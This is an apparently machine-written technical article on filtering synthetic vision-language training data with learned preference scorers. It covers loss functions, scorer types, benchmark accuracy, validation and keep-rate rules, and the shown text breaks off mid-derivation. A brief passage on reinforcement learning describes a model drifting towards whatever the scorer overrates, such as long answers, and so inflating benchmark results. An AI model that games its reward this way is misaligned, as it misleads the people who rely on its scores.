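# Filtering synthetic training data for vision-language models with a learned preference scorer

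## What a preference scorer is and what it filters

A preference scorer, which many researchers call a reward model, is a model trained to give an example a number that predicts how much people would prefer it. Developers of vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and answer in text) use scorers to filter synthetic data, which is training examples produced by another model. They generate more examples than they need, score them all, and train on the ones that score well.

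In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman at a bus stop with a grey dog on a lead, and the question is what the dog is doing. A model writes two answers. The correct one is that the dog is sitting by the woman's left foot and looking at the road. The other is that the dog is chewing a ball while its owner waits for the bus, but there is no ball in the picture. The scorer takes in the photograph, the question and one answer at a time, and returns 1.9 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the other. The developer keeps the correct answer as a training example and discards the other, without anyone checking either.

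### Vision-language models and their training data

Most vision-language models have the three parts that Lee and Hwang list in *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026): a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. The adapter, often a small two-layer network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model takes the mapped vectors as input, as if they were text, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In the models that the data-curation company DatologyAI trained for *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the encoder turns each tile of 384 by 384 pixels into 729 vectors, which a compression step reduces to 243.

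The DatologyAI team divides training a vision-language model into four phases. Pretraining on many images with text connects the image encoder to the language model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce given answers. Preference optimization trains it on judgements of which answers are better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify, such as the result of a sum. A scorer can filter the data for any of the first three phases.

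Training a vision-language model takes many questions and answers about images, which are slow and expensive for people to write, so models now write much of this data. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth from LLaVA-Instruct, with about 158,000 examples written with GPT-4, through ShareGPT4V, with 1.2 million captions, to MAmmoTH-VL, with about 12 million question-answer pairs with reasoning, produced using open models. *Bee* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) released 15 million pairs, of which, by the paper's count, about 12.1 million have short model-written reasoning and 2.9 million have long. Much of this material comes from a few commercial systems. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) reported that the strongest vision-language models with downloadable weights relied heavily on the output of proprietary ones. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes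 much the same situation, except that some developers now do not disclose their data at all.

Clark and colleagues avoided closed vision-language models, but four of their datasets are still synthetic. For one, their captioning model described scenes from 200,000 videos, and a language model used the descriptions to write a million questions and answers. *VisionFoundry* (2026) also uses synthetic images, to teach perceptual skills that natural photo collections may not cover systematically.

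A model that writes questions from image descriptions can easily produce ones that can be answered without the image. Lee and Hwang check for this by comparing a vision-language model's loss (how poorly it predicts the words of the given answer, on average) with the image and with a blurred version. For an answer about a white cat on the floor next to its bowl, the correct photograph lowered the loss by 0.923 compared with the blurred version. A photograph of a cat that was not white lowered it by 0.409, and a photograph of a dog raised it by 0.520. An example with a difference near zero teaches the model little about using images.

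Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Does the Question Really Matter?* that such examples can do harm. They selected samples whose answers an evaluating model accepted much more readily when given the question, which they take as a sign of a verbal shortcut. Training on 10% or 15% of the data chosen this way gave worse results than training on a random subset of the same size. The data came from Vision-Flan, which people curated, so the problem is not limited to machine-written questions. A scorer that judges answers can easily miss it, because the answer to a question that needs no image may be true.

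Hallucinations, statements about the image that it does not support, are the better-known fault. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that the generating model's hallucinations and biases can pass into the dataset. The makers of Docmatix, a set of questions about document pages, removed about 15% of their question-answer pairs as hallucinated or unanswerable. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines CHAIR, a common measure, as the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned. A caption that names five objects, one of them absent from the image, scores 0.2. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses an invented colour or action.

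CHAIR also does not penalize omissions. A caption of a crowded street that correctly mentions only one car gets a perfect score of zero. Grounding, the agreement of a text with what the image shows, is therefore not enough to make the text good. People who compare captions usually also care about what is missing.

### How a scorer learns from comparisons

A preference scorer is trained on comparisons. An annotator sees an image, a question and two answers, and marks the better answer. The annotator is often another model. *Learning What Matters* (2026) sorts seven widely used preference datasets by where their labels came from. AI systems supplied the preferences in three, and people made or checked most of the preferences in the other four. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare answers for part of their data and used checking programs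 for mathematics. A scorer trained on GPT-4o's labels learns to predict GPT-4o's preferences, so it reflects people's preferences only to the extent that GPT-4o's match theirs.

Zang and colleagues built their scorer from an already trained vision-language model. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a "score head" that turns the model's averaged internal state into a single number. They then trained the language model and the score head on the comparisons and left the image-reading parts unchanged.

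The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *r* is the score and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

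$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scorer}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here *x* is the image and its question, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer the annotator preferred, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one they rejected, and 𝔼 is the average over all comparisons.

In the bus stop example, the true answer scored 1.9 and the answer with the ball scored 0.4, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the true answer is σ(1.9 − 0.4), or about 0.82. This comparison adds −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20 to the loss if the annotator prefers the true answer, and −log 0.18 ≈ 1.70 if she prefers the one with the ball. The gradient on each score is also about four and a half times as large in the second case, so a few careless labels on easy comparisons can do disproportionate damage.

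The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question about the same image. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about the bus stop would therefore leave the loss unchanged. Filtering, however, often puts answers about different images on one list and applies a single cut-off, even though the loss does not put their scores on a common scale. Zang and colleagues found that average scores differed between kinds of task, such as general questions, text-rich images and reasoning. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), a paper on text-only models, reports that a single cut-off for all questions shifted the mix of topics.

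The score is also a single number that combines every aspect of an example, meaning each quality people care about, such as accuracy, detail, style or safety. A score of 0.4 could mean that the answer is false or merely dull.

### What the scorer selects, and for which use

A scorer can select images, captions, questions or answers. For images, it rates each picture against the image generator's prompt. For captions, it rates each caption against a given picture, and the developer keeps a top share, such as 30%, called the keep rate. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a single scorer to rate both generated images and written answers.

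Questions are harder to score than answers, because most scorers are trained on comparisons between answers. *CoT-Self-Instruct* has a model answer each question several times, scores every answer, and gives the question the lowest score, so one poor answer is enough to rule the question out.

Developers commonly filter answers in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes *n* candidates for one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can also score an existing dataset and remove the lowest-scoring examples. Zang and colleagues tried the second method on two instruction datasets, ALLaVA and LLaVA-Video-178K, and report that low scores were associated with hallucinations, empty answers and images unrelated to the text. They illustrate this with low-scoring examples in which human experts explained the error. These examples show that bad data can score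 low, but not how much good data also scores low.

What survives goes into one of two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce the kept answer *y*, token by token, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and π<sub>θ</sub> the probability that the model in training assigns. The score itself plays no further part. An answer that barely passed the cut-off counts for as much as the best one in the set, and the model never learns what the rejected answers looked like.

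The other use keeps the rejected answers. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and a scorer can make such pairs by taking a high-scored and a low-scored candidate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on them. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training:

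$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the same Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. The score is now the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gives an answer and the probability the frozen copy π<sub>ref</sub> gives it, multiplied by a constant β that the developer sets.

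Before the first training step, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3. The difference is 5, which β scales to 0.5 inside the sigmoid, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would fall to the same value if the log-probability of the better answer dropped by 1 and that of the worse one by 6. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the better answer becomes less likely, which cannot happen with supervised fine-tuning on that answer.

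### Filtering and reinforcement learning

In filtering, all scoring happens before training starts. The dataset then stays fixed, and the scorer does not rate new answers from the model being trained. DPO on scored pairs also counts as filtering if the developer builds the pairs before training.

Reinforcement learning puts the scorer inside the training loop. The model writes an answer, the scorer rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-rated answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. Zang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also keeps the model close to its starting point. They used the same scorer for data cleaning and, after training, for best-of-n selection when the model answers users.

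The difference between filtering and reinforcement learning matters when the scorer is wrong. A filter can only choose among answers the generator wrote. If the scorer overrates long answers, the filtered set will contain too many of them, but none longer than the longest candidate. Under reinforcement learning, the model can keep moving towards whatever the scorer overrates and produce answers unlike any available when the scorer was trained. To keep the scorer from equating length with quality, Zang and colleagues removed comparisons in which the preferred answer was much longer than the other. Without this step, their PPO-trained model scored higher on benchmarks, which they attributed to the judge models' bias towards long answers.

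Filtering is the milder form of pressure, though it still passes the scorer's errors on to the model. A very low keep rate or a very large *n* brings it closer to the stronger form.

### From similarity to preference

Early large-scale filters checked whether captions matched their images, without using human preferences. LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of images and captions from the web, was filtered with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as vectors and places matching ones close together. Pairs whose vectors were too far apart were dropped. This catches a caption that belongs to another picture, but it poorly predicts which of two fitting captions people would choose. Researchers on image generators therefore began to retrain CLIP on human choices between images, and scorers such as PickScore and HPS came out in 2023. In December 2023, *Filter & Align* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues,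 2023) applied the idea to training data for vision-language models, using a scorer trained on human rankings of captions. By 2025, Zang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues were building scorers from whole vision-language models, which can handle the long texts, high-resolution images and videos that CLIP handles poorly.

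## Choosing and training the scorer

A scorer's inputs and training examples determine what it can judge. It can't check an answer against a photograph unless it receives the photograph as input, and training only on comparisons between pictures gives it no practice judging answers. Developers choose among roughly six kinds of scorer.

| Kind of scorer | Receives | Learned from | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
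| Image-text similarity (CLIP) | an image and a short text | images with their captions | which of two fitting captions people would prefer |
| Image preference model (ImageReward, PickScore, HPS) | a prompt and a generated image | people's choices between generated images | answers to questions about an image |
| Text-only reward model | a question and an answer | comparisons of written answers | whether the answer is true of the image |
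| Multimodal reward model | an image, a question and an answer | comparisons of answers about images, many labelled by other models | aspects that played no part in those comparisons |
| Small vision-language model as judge | an image and a caption | marks given by a larger model | faults the larger model overlooks |
| Scorer without human labels | an image and a caption | captions and damaged copies of them | faults unlike the damage |

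### From similarity scores to multimodal scorers

CLIP was trained to match an image with its own caption rather than the captions of other images. Naming the right topic can be enough for a match, so CLIP often misses a wrong colour or number. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS suit pipelines that generate images, because they were trained on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. Those choices don't record why people preferred an image, so anything that attracted the annotators, including a pretty face, can raise the scores of similar images.

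In the bus stop example, a text-only reward model can't detect that the picture contains no ball, and it may well score the livelier false answer higher. A developer can give it a caption instead of the photograph, but then it can check answers only against what the caption mentions. Text comparisons are plentiful, though. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model as a scorer on 400,000 text comparisons, then on 20,000 comparisons with captions in place of images or videos, and finally on 20,000 with the images or videos themselves. The scorer reached 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons between answers about images. Without the final stage it reached 72.6%, and without the text stage 68.8%. A scorer can evidently learn much of its task from text, so it can easily end up scoring answers without making enough use of the image.

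Multimodal reward models take in the image, the question and the answer together, but their training data have gaps. All four safety datasets that Zang and colleagues list contain only text, so their scorer has little basis for recognising an answer that is unsafe because of what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward, which scores both images and answers, on about 236,000 samples. Of these, 50,000 concern written answers about still images, and all 50,000 come from one dataset, LLaVA-Critic. UnifiedReward outputs text, either a score for one answer or a sentence naming the better of two. Wang and colleagues kept the different scoring scales of their source datasets, so a 4 on one task may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

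A discriminative scorer returns only a number, while a generative scorer writes a verdict. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained both types on the same multimodal comparisons, and neither was consistently better on VL-RewardBench. With 8 billion parameters, the generative scorer reached 66.6% and the discriminative one 64.3%. With 4 billion, the discriminative scorer was slightly ahead, at 61.2% to 60.5%. The discriminative type is more practical for filtering millions of examples because it needs only one pass per answer. A generative scorer has to write out its verdict, and one that compares answers in pairs has to run again for every comparison.

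### Small judges and scorers without human labels

If a large commercial model is too expensive to run over a whole dataset, a developer can train a small one to imitate it. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 5,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 10 and explain each score. After checking the scores by hand, they trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, to produce the same scores and explanations. They then ran it over 20,000 web pairs and kept the 3,500 that scored 9 or higher.

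The kept captions had higher CLIP similarity to their images than those in a random subset of the same size (0.313 against 0.297). A captioning model trained on the kept captions beat one trained on all 20,000 pairs in 59.4% of 500 comparisons judged by Gemini. That result is weaker evidence of better captions than it appears, because the filter imitates Gemini's own marks. Toibazar and colleagues also did not train a captioning model on the random subset.

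The marks are also coarse. In a separate sample of 4,994 web pairs, 3,238 received a 7 or an 8. A cut-off at 9 would keep 19% of that sample and one at 7 would keep 84%, with few options in between.

*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes UniFilter, a scorer trained on real images paired with texts that a model wrote at four intended levels of quality, rather than on existing captions rated for quality. UniFilter scores both captions and longer documents that mix text with images. Its training examples of poor text were written by a model asked to write poorly, and their flaws may differ from the mistakes a model makes when it is trying to write well.

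In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained their scorer without ratings or preferences. They damaged existing captions with simple text edits, such as changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other edits shuffled the clauses, replaced the end of the caption or substituted another image's caption. The scorer learned to rate each original above its damaged versions. The team left the base vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a single layer of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score. This layer had 2,048 parameters for the smallest model.

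The team used labelled comparisons only to choose which layer of Qwen3-VL to read from. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reading from an intermediate layer gave 5.8 points more accuracy than reading from the last one. With the largest base model, the scorer reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o.

The mathematics shows what such a scorer learns. In an idealised version of the training, the best possible score for a caption *y* of an image *x* is

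$$s^{\star}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\bar q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

where *p* is the probability of meeting *y* as an original caption, *q̄* the probability of meeting it as a damaged one, and β and *C* are constants. The score rises with how much more *y* resembles an original than a damaged copy. Nothing in the formula measures how wrong a caption is, so a false statement of a kind that the edits never produce can go unpunished.

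If the damaged captions all come from other images, the formula only measures whether an image and a caption share a topic, much as CLIP's does. Li and colleagues trained one scorer that way, and it did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model. In another experiment, they used people's captions as the better examples and a model's captions of the same images as the worse ones. The resulting scorer agreed with human preferences only 36% of the time, and in best-of-n selection it chose captions with more hallucinations. The two sets of captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and the scorer could have learned from any of those differences. Treating every human-written answer as better than every synthetic one carries the same risk.

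### Building a scorer: the example of Filter & Align

Later projects still follow most of the steps that Zhang and colleagues took in *Filter & Align*.

They began with 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection, spread evenly over its 80 kinds of object. Each photograph received 8 to 10 captions, which included the collection's own human captions, output from three captioning models, and new versions by hired annotators. This mixture exposes the scorer to both human and machine errors.

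Trained annotators then ranked the captions of each photograph by comparing them two at a time. A ranking of *m* captions yields up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for 8 captions and 45 for 10. A thousand photographs can therefore yield tens of thousands of comparisons, although many overlap and all concern the same thousand scenes.

The team built the scorer by freezing BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, and training a small network on top of it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Freezing BLIP makes sense with so little data, but it also prevents the scorer from learning to detect anything that BLIP does not already represent.

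Finally, they scored every image-caption pair in a large pool and kept the top-scoring share, which cut the pool from 130 million pairs to 15.5 million. Compared with training on the whole pool, training on the filtered pairs improved performance by an average of 2.9% on retrieval (finding the right caption for an image, or the reverse) and 11.5% on captioning.

The retrieval gain comes from a subset of 23 million pairs, not from the smallest subset, which has 15 million. At 15 million, the paper's tables show an average retrieval gain of only about 0.7 points, and both MSCOCO retrieval scores are lower than with the full pool. The captioning gain holds at 15 million, at about 11 points in the same tables. Part of that gain may reflect style, because the scorer learned from rankings that included MSCOCO captions, and one of the two captioning tests compares the model's output with MSCOCO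 captions.

The experiment on the full pool did not include a model trained on a random subset of the same size, but a smaller experiment with 10.4 million pairs did. The team trained models on the filtered half, a random half and the whole set, then measured how often each model found the right caption for a photograph in the Flickr30K collection. The model trained on the filtered half was right 81.6% of the time, clearly better than the 74.0% for the random half and about the same as the 81.0% for the whole set.

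*Filter & Align* filtered image-caption pairs from three web-crawled collections, none of them synthetic. Machine-written captions appeared only among those that people ranked, so the paper is indirect evidence about synthetic data. Web captions often have little to do with the picture, while captions from a good model are usually fluent and on topic, and their errors tend to be in details, which are harder to detect. The closest the paper comes to a direct comparison is with a method that writes synthetic captions for web images and then removes the poor ones. Training on 17.6 million filtered web pairs gave slightly better captions than training on that method's 129 million pairs.

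### How the annotation instructions shape the scorer

The annotators for *Filter & Align* worked with four written criteria:

- Accuracy: the caption matches the image and invents nothing.
- Completeness: it mentions the main objects.
- Vividness: it gives their number, appearance, actions and state.
- Context: it conveys the background and atmosphere.

Three of the four reward saying more, and none rewards brevity. As a result, the scorer's top-rated web captions were much longer than those that CLIP rated highest, with more objects and details. Such captions help a model learn to write descriptions, but they helped less with recognising objects. On the standard ImageNet test, a model trained on CLIP's selection from the 10.4 million pairs reached 51.3%, while one trained on the selection made by the scorer that learned from human rankings reached 48.5%.

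In EvalMuse, one of the datasets used for UnifiedReward, at least three annotators give each generated image an overall score from 1 to 5 and record whether each element of the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues count an element as present if at least two annotators agree. A prompt for "a red kettle on a wooden table" would produce separate labels for its elements, so a scorer can be trained directly to check content. The Human Preference Dataset, also used for UnifiedReward, records only how many votes each of two images received, so a scorer trained on it has to infer the reasons for the votes.

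*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the criterion part of the input. For its benchmark, annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt and judged the two responses separately under each one. The same answer can therefore win under one criterion and lose under another. For the bus stop photograph, "It is sitting" wins if the criterion is a short reply but loses to the longer true answer if the criterion is usefulness to a blind reader.

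Three doctoral students found comparing responses difficult, even with detailed guidelines. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. They trained their scorer on 248,000 general comparisons and 69,000 with a written criterion, and it picked the right response in 73.7% of the benchmark's pairs, excluding ties. However, GPT-4o wrote the criteria for the 69,000, so what the scorer learned about what people might ask for comes largely from another model.

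Developers should write the annotation instructions to suit the training set they want. If they want short answers, they have to tell annotators so, because annotators asked only for detail will teach the scorer to rate longer answers higher.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

Benchmarks for scorers consist of pairs of responses for which people have already chosen the better one. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the same response, and guessing gives about 50%. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists the three main benchmarks for answers about images: VL-RewardBench with 1,247 samples, Multimodal RewardBench with 4,711 released samples, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench with 170. At an accuracy of 70%, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way on 1,247 samples and about 7 on 170, so small differences on the smallest benchmark mean very little.

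Scores on *Multimodal RewardBench* have risen quickly. The best models reached 72% when Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) released it. A year later, Wang, Huo and colleagues measured 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.5% for their own 8-billion-parameter scorer. On VL-RewardBench, their scorer beat Gemini, 75.9% to 73.4%.

An average can also hide differences that matter for filtering. *Learning What Matters* reports nearly identical averages over the three parts of VL-RewardBench for the scorer of Zang and colleagues (68.6%) and another scorer, Skywork-VL-Reward (68.8%). But Zang's scorer does better on general questions (80.1% to 65.8%), while Skywork does better on hallucinations (79.8% to 65.3%). Skywork is therefore the better choice for a developer whose main worry is invented objects.

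Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. They collected responses from 23 recent models and agents. For the three tasks that involve generating images, they removed pairs on which nearly all of nine judge models agreed. Three people then judged each remaining pair, and the team dropped pairs that drew strong disagreement or no clear preference. The results below cover two of the four tasks: choosing between generated images and choosing between written solutions to visual problems.

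| Scorer or judge | Images (%) | Written solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0 | – |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | – |
| PickScore | 58.6 | – |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted as a judge | 64.1 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted as a judge | 70.5 | 83.8 |

CLIP similarity is barely better than guessing here. Training on human preferences helps, and the tested version of UnifiedReward scores 9.4 points higher on images than its base model. On written solutions, the task closest to filtering answers, the gain is only 1.4 points, and a larger general-purpose model with a good prompt does much better. A scorer can also go out of date as the models it judges improve. Hu and colleagues suspect that the older scorers fail partly because they were trained on the output of earlier image generators, which had different faults.

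In best-of-n selection, all candidates come from one model. On images, Gemini 3 Pro matched human preferences on 70.4% of pairs from the same model, compared with 79.7% of pairs from two different models. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 59.1% and 71.0%. Two answers from one model tend to be of similar quality, so accuracy measured on pairs from different models overstates how accurate a scorer will be in best-of-n selection.

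Newer benchmarks are closer to that use. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces 240 human rankings of the outputs of eight models, drawn from real user conversations, though the candidates being compared still come from different models. It also introduces a scorer that reads all the candidates in a single pass and compares them with each other.

### Why a high benchmark score may not help selection

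In October 2026 Li and colleagues reported that a scorer's benchmark rank did not predict how well it picked the best of *n* candidates. They had Qwen3-VL models write 16 candidates for each of 2,500 prompts, then compared the picks of several scorers with those of simple alternatives such as a majority vote among the candidates.

On a set of hard questions where the majority vote was wrong 32% of the time, the smaller scorer beat the vote by 10.8 points and the larger one beat it by 7.2, although the larger one ranked higher on benchmarks. Choosing the candidate that an untrained model gave the highest probability worked about as well as the smaller scorer. The majority vote beat the scorers on two standard sets of questions, where agreement among candidates was a good sign of correctness. On captions, the scorers trained on damaged text reduced hallucination no more than taking the model's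 most likely caption did, even though much better candidates were available.

The team then trained a scorer on 3,462 pairs of the models' own candidates, which simple automatic checks had labelled as right or wrong. Captions chosen by this scorer had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower on CHAIR, which measures invented objects. On VL-RewardBench, the same scorer got 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the scorers it replaced. The team used CHAIR both to label the caption pairs and to measure the result, so the gain is certain only for the objects that CHAIR counts.

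These results seem to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found a correlation above 0.8 between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of best-of-8 selection. But Hu and colleagues compared seven general-purpose models of widely varying strength, each judging candidates in a knockout tournament, while Li and colleagues compared small scorers of similar strength, built by one method. A benchmark can separate a strong judge from a weak one and still fail to order scorers that are a few points apart, which is often the choice a developer faces. The October finding also comes from one team's scorers, and it is unclear how far it extends to large ones trained on human comparisons.

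### Validating a scorer before use

A developer can check with fairly little effort whether a scorer works on a particular kind of data. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, tested four scorers before filtering training data about Southeast Asia. They drew 500 pairs from a collection of regional images that people had rated, and counted how often each scorer gave the higher score to the image with the higher human rating. VisionReward-Image did so for 46.6% of the pairs, UnifiedReward for 44.2%, ImageReward for 39.4% and HPSv2 for 38.4%.

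All four scorers did worse than random guessing. On 500 pairs, guessing would score between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 95 of 100 such tests, and only VisionReward-Image falls within that range. The test counts ties as failures, which can lower the accuracy of a scorer that gives coarse scores. Cahyawijaya and colleagues nevertheless used UnifiedReward, with a cut-off of 3, because it was fast and nearly as accurate as the best of the four. A better conclusion would have been that none of the scorers was fit for the purpose.

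A useful test starts with the developer's own candidates, from the generator and prompts that will supply the training data. At least two people should compare pairs of candidates for the same prompt without seeing the scores. Their agreement with each other gives a realistic ceiling. If the scorer agrees with them on a share *a* of *m* pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

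A measured agreement of 60% on 200 pairs could mean a true rate anywhere from 53% to 67%. Several hundred pairs are a sensible minimum, and the developer will need more to get separate figures for accuracy, detail and safety, or for different kinds of image. If the judge compares two answers at once, the developer should run each pair in both orders, as Hu and colleagues do, because such models are often biased towards the first answer.

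The scorer should also have to beat trivial rules, such as always choosing the longer answer. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, Li and colleagues' smallest scorer reached 99.8%, while a larger one built by the same method reached 18.7%. The two had learned opposite preferences for answer length, so neither figure measures how well they judge safety.

People need to check the cut-off separately, because agreement on pairs does not show where to put it. They should look at random samples from both sides and estimate how many of the rejected examples are good and how many of the kept ones are bad. The last check is a small trial of the selection itself, in which the scorer chooses among the candidates for a few hundred prompts and people compare its choices with candidates picked at random.

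## Deciding how much data to keep

A scorer only ranks examples, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing which ones to keep. Two rules that keep the same number of examples can keep very different ones. Suppose a model has written four answers to one question about each of 1,000 photographs, and the developer wants to keep about 1,000 of the 4,000 answers.

### Selection rules

A fixed threshold keeps every answer above a chosen score. It suits faults that disqualify an answer regardless of the alternatives, such as being empty or unsafe, and scores that fall into separate good and bad clusters. The developer can't know in advance how many answers will pass, and the number changes with the generator and each new version of the scorer. A threshold can also remove more data than its value suggests. LAION's filter dropped image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.28, and *Scaling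 Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that this left only about 10% of a web crawl.

Keeping the top share of the pool fixes the size of the training set, which helps when the training budget is fixed. But this rule keeps bad answers when the pool is poor and discards good ones when the pool is good. It also ranks answers about different photographs together, so all four answers about a clear picture of one dog may make the top 25% while none about a crowded street do. This can shrink whole subjects. When Wiedmann and colleagues had models rate the FineVision data on four qualities, mathematics scored low on all four, so a single cut-off would remove a lot of it. When one filter follows another, the shares multiply, so Align²LLaVA's two successive 30% filters leave 9% of the data.

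Best-of-4 selection keeps the highest-scoring of four answers for each photograph, so the mix of photographs and questions stays the same. It compares only answers to the same question, as the scorer was trained to do. However, it discards good second answers, and it keeps an answer even when all four are wrong. Applying a low score threshold afterwards removes the questions that no candidate answered well. This method suits a developer who trusts the questions and can generate several answers to each.

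Soft weighting gives each answer more influence the higher its score *r*, usually through the weight

$$w = e^{\lambda r},$$

where the developer sets the strength λ. The weight can multiply the example's loss in training, or it can set the odds of drawing the example into a smaller set. This suits a scorer that is informative but imprecise, because an example slightly below the line still has some influence. If the weights go into the loss, the rule discards nothing. False answers then stay in the training set with a small weight, and training takes as long as before.

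A developer can also enforce variety by dividing the pool by topic or kind of task and taking the best examples from each group. Another method, farthest point selection, repeatedly adds the example least similar to those already chosen. These methods suit broad training sets, where keeping only the top-scoring share could drop rare subjects. However, they replace some high-scoring examples from large groups with weaker ones from small groups, and they preserve only the kinds of variety that the grouping or similarity measure captures.

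### What a stricter rule gains

If scores follow a normal distribution, the gain from each rule is easy to calculate. Keeping a top share *p* raises the mean score, in standard deviations, by

$$\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p},$$

where *z<sub>p</sub>* is the cut-off and φ the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.1755, so the gain is 0.1755/0.10, or about 1.76.

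| Rule | Rise in mean score | Rise in human judgement if the correlation is 0.5 | Distance from the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top 30% | 1.16 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.88 | 2.30 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4.61 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The third column assumes a straight-line relationship between score and human judgement. With a correlation of 0.5, people judge an answer that scores one standard deviation higher to be half a standard deviation better on average. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% discards nine tenths of the remaining data and raises average human judgement by about 0.45 standard deviations.

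Scorer benchmarks report agreement on pairs rather than correlation. If both quantities are normally distributed, a correlation ρ corresponds to agreement on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of random pairs. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means agreement on two thirds of pairs, and agreement on 60% means a correlation of only 0.31. With a scorer that agrees with people on 60% of pairs, keeping the top 10% improves human judgement by about 0.54 standard deviations. One that agrees on 70% gains about 0.68 from the top 30%, with three times as much data left. Improving the scorer can thus be worth more than tightening the filter.

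These figures are optimistic for very strict rules. The highest scores in a large pool come partly from whatever the scorer overrates, so the straight line tends to flatten near the top. The best-of-4 figure is measured in units of the spread among answers to the same question. If half the variance in the pool comes from differences between photographs, best-of-4 raises the mean by only about 0.73 of the pool's standard deviation. Keeping a top share raises the mean partly through differences between photographs, even if those differences only mean that some photographs are easier to describe.

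### How far selection moves the data

The last column of the table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of kept examples is from the original distribution. It is the average, over the kept examples, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised each example's probability. Keeping only the top-scoring share divides each kept example's probability by the keep rate, so the divergence is ln(1/keep rate). For a keep rate of 10%, this is ln 10, or 2.30.

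Best-of-*n* changes probabilities gradually. If an answer outscores a share *u* of the generator's possible answers, selection multiplies its probability by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With *n* = 4, the factor is nearly 4 for the best answers, 0.5 for the median one and close to zero for the worst. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

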